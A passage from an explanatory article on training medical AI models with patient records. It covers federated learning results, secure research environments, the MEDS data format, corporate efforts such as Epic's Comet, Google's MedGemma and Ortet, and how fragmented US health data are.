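| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
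| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Record model, one pass | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Record model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

The record models transferred much better than the older methods, losing about 0.02 compared with nearly 0.08. The better record model gained only 0.006 from pooling, and boosted trees did very slightly worse with pooled data at two of the three hospitals.

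Burkhart and colleagues correctly conclude that federated learning preserves most of the performance of pooled training. But it lost the improvement that pooling had made over local training, so a hospital with plenty of its own data would have gained nothing by joining. They ran this comparison with the one-pass model, for which pooling had added 0.013 to the average. FedAvg with ten rounds scored 0.781, slightly below the 0.787 that the hospitals achieved separately. A variant with momentum, which carries over some of the previous round's change, did a little better, matching local training at the University of Chicago and falling slightly behind it at the other two hospitals. A third method, FedAdam, was far worse.

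The results differed when the team cut the amount of local data. A model trained by the other two hospitals then generally beat the local one until the local hospital had about 3,000 stays, though the exact number depended on the hospital and the measure. A new or small intensive-care unit could therefore start with the shared model and rely more on its own records as they accumulate. This matches the middle view, except that the starting model comes from other hospitals' records instead of the web.

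The study's data come from three teaching hospitals, two of them in the same city, so they poorly represent the variety of a national pool. They also cover only about a thousandth as many patients as Comet's data. The study is good evidence that adding records from two more large hospitals does little for intensive care. It can't show what records from 300 hospitals would do, especially for rare diseases, which were not among the 12 outcomes.

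Federated learning prevents any single theft from exposing all the records at once, but it does not remove the risk of memorisation. The shared model still learns from everyone's records, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from the parameters that hospitals send.

### Secure environments and shared code

A secure research environment brings the researchers to the data. They log in to a closed system, run their analyses there, and can take out only results that staff have checked. Both Foresight and the European regulation rely on this. It protects well against copying and careless sharing, and it suits a national health service that already holds the records centrally. However, a model with a billion parameters is much harder to check before release than a table of averages. Researchers are also limited to the processors the environment provides, which may be too few to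 train a large model. The Foresight dispute also showed that keeping records secure doesn't settle which uses of them people agreed to.

A cheaper approach is to share only the training code. Matthew McDermott of Columbia University leads the team behind the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), a simple format for coded records. According to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, MEDS reduces any record to who the patient is, when something happened, and what it was. The furosemide given to the man with heart failure would become one line with his patient number, the time, and a code for the drug with its dose. A training program written for MEDS at one hospital can then run at another without anyone rewriting it.

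MEDS gives hospitals a common layout for storing patient events but doesn't require them to agree on what the codes mean. That makes it quick to adopt, and 21 institutions in 12 countries had done so by May 2026, when the team described it in *NEJM AI*. Projects that used it needed 33% to 70% fewer lines of code. But a shared layout doesn't enable a Stanford model to interpret British drug codes. Hospitals can easily share a training procedure, which each then uses to train its own model.

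McDermott thinks this is often better than pooling. He told Columbia DBMI that sharing records increases the risk of a leak, and that combining data from a cancer centre and a children's clinic before training may not make sense because they look at patients so differently. The small gains in the federated study fit his second point. Comet's developers would presumably answer that a large enough model can learn how the two settings differ, since the record shows which department the patient visited.

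Shared code is also useful to people who doubt that models need patient records at all. If many hospitals can run the same test without releasing any data, researchers can test a general model on patients from 21 institutions instead of one in Boston.

### Who is training on records now

Companies have strong reasons to take a side in this argument, and it helps to know which data each of them actually uses.

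Epic stands to gain if Comet looks good. It sells record software to the hospitals whose data fill Cosmos, and it employs most of Comet's developers. The others include researchers from Microsoft and Yale. Only health systems that contribute to Cosmos may use the database and the products built on it, so the better Comet looks, the more a hospital gives up by staying out or by buying its software elsewhere.

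Microsoft has a second project with the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. In *Mayo’s latest AI bet*, Olsen (2026) reported in June that the two are building a frontier model, which they say should support earlier and more accurate diagnosis and better treatment planning. Mayo would most obviously contribute its records and its doctors' judgement, because Microsoft can get published text without a hospital's help. The effect on privacy depends on whether the model trains on those records or only reads them during use.

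*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents the model, released on 3 December 2026, as Google's most advanced open model for health care. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) describes it as "trained to parse electronic health records", which could be misread as meaning that it was trained on real patient records. A developer can train a model to parse records without using real ones. According to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the model draws on records when it is in use, by writing database queries that fetch a patient's history and then reasoning about the results. On MedAgentBench, a test of such tasks, the larger version scored 86.3%, against 81.3% for Gemma 4, the general model it was built on.

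The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists the text-only training data for Google's first MedGemma as about 199,000 questions from public sets, mostly medical exams, and 200,000 synthetic examples written by a larger model. The patient data came from images. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the part of the model that processes images had trained on de-identified chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans, among others. Even the test of reading patient records used synthetic ones. In a copy of the card hosted by AlphaNeural, the small MedGemma scored 67.6 on that test, below the 70.9 of the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, although a larger MedGemma trained specifically on the record format did much better.

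Google benefits when developers build on its models, which it also offers through its paid cloud service. Hospitals may prefer to download MedGemma 2 and run it on their own servers. Some organisations have already adapted MedGemma models to local needs. Jacaranda Health fine-tuned MedGemma for a text-message service for mothers in Tanzania, Faisal reports, and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi is adapting it to sort outpatients by urgency. Offering models for local adaptation puts the middle view into practice without pooling patient records.

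Ortet, a New York company that launched in September 2026, is betting that public text can't substitute for patient data. Ortet (2026) announced a $500 million commitment from the investor Thoreau to build a model of the whole patient, covering biology, treatment, hospital operations and money. Pennic (2026) adds that the company plans to train models from scratch, and mentions "proprietary data networks". The most important part of the plan is still unclear, because the launch announcement doesn't name a hospital or any other source of patient records.

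Ortet's chief executive is Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who co-wrote the Lang1 paper, which argued that general models are not clinical enough for hospital operations. The paper came out ten months before the launch, and its results can be judged on their own merits, but Cho now runs a company that will be worth far more if the paper's conclusion is right. Thoreau also has an interest, because another of its businesses, Ensemble, manages more than $55 billion of patient revenue for health-care providers. Lang1 predicted insurance denials better than general models did, and a model that does this could pay for itself without improving anyone's health.

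Some academic critics of public training data also have commercial ties. Kinetic Systems, a research company, offers AI developers datasets and tests "grounded in real-world healthcare data". It says its team contributed to MedHELM, the MEDS paper and the 2023 review of 84 medical models. The review's criticisms were sound when it appeared, but some of the people who made them may now profit from addressing them.

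### How scattered US records really are

Health data in the United States are less fragmented than they used to be. Cho said at the launch that health data are too fragmented for learning to happen at scale. Many people say the same about the United States, and it is a good argument for investing in a company that would combine the data. But one vendor already holds de-identified records of more than 300 million patients in a single format, with duplicates merged. Large insurance databases cover well over 100 million people, in less detail. American hospitals also exchange records over national networks when a patient seeks care somewhere new.

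The main remaining obstacle is permission to use the records. Universities and start-ups that contribute no patients cannot use Epic's Cosmos database, and the networks that transfer records between emergency departments exist mainly for treatment. A new pool would duplicate much of what Epic has, at great expense, to put it under different control. Opening Cosmos to outside researchers, inside a secure environment, would cost less and would let people outside Epic check its Comet model.

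Cosmos still has gaps. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge that patients also get care from health systems outside it, so their records can be missing care from before, during and after the period covered. Cosmos also lacks hospitals that use other software, and Comet was trained only on codes, which left out doctors' notes. A pool that filled those gaps would add new information. The case for a pool that only collected more of the same coded events would depend on its value for rare diseases and small groups, and its builders would need to test the model on those patients, which Epic's team has not yet done.
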